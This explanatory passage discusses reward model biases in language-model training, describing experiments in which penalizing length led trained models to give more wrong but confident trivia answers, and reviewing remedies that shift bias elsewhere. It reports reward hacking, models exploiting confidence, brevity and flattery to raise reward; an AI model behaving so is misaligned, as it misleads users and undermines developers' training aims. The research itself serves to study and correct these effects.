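Even when the assumptions hold, a correction that is right on average may miss a bias that affects few pairs. If only 2% of pairs differ in their use of a stock phrase, a set of 500 human-labeled pairs will contain about ten such pairs, too few to measure the AI labeler's preference for the phrase.

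### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias from a reward can increase the student's incentive to exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. It happens because features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and a reward model may reward several of them. If a developer penalizes one, the student can still raise its reward through the others.

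In their main experiment, they trained a small Llama model with the reward

$$\tilde r=r-\lambda\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the size of a penalty on length. Suppose a careful answer of 200 tokens scores 10 and a blunt one of 150 tokens scores 9. With $\lambda=4$, the penalties are 8 and 6, so the blunt answer wins by 3 to 2. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, and Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. A length penalty therefore gives the student another reason to drop them.

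Twelve students, four trained at each of three penalty levels, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and open-ended trivia questions. For each trivia answer, the student also stated how likely it was to be correct.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
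| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended and did not hurt performance on multiple-choice questions. But with the larger penalty, students gave more wrong trivia answers while their stated confidence rose slightly, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Students trained without a penalty showed no such change, so the penalty must have caused it. Agreement with users who challenged a correct answer did not change significantly.

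The evidence that training shifted towards confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only four points, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell. The researchers did not test whether these students' more confident answers received higher rewards than less confident answers of the same length. The experiment used only one starting model and one reward model, and the four students with the larger penalty varied enough that the 95% range for their trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

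A penalty on length could also favor flattery. In 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter on average than the rest. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not clearly increase flattery.

A remedy can also appear to work because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across all responses to a set of prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared only responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training, all four of the newer reward models now favored shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before. A different method, which removes the length signal from inside the reward model,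 reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models tested and improved the selected responses for four.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Studies of twelve of the remedies reported improvements in the trained models or the selected responses, but did not check a stated list of other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each remedy on at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the responses produced after training or selection. By that standard, the RewardBench scores in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* cannot show whether the counterexamples increased the preference for some sixth feature, because RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses.
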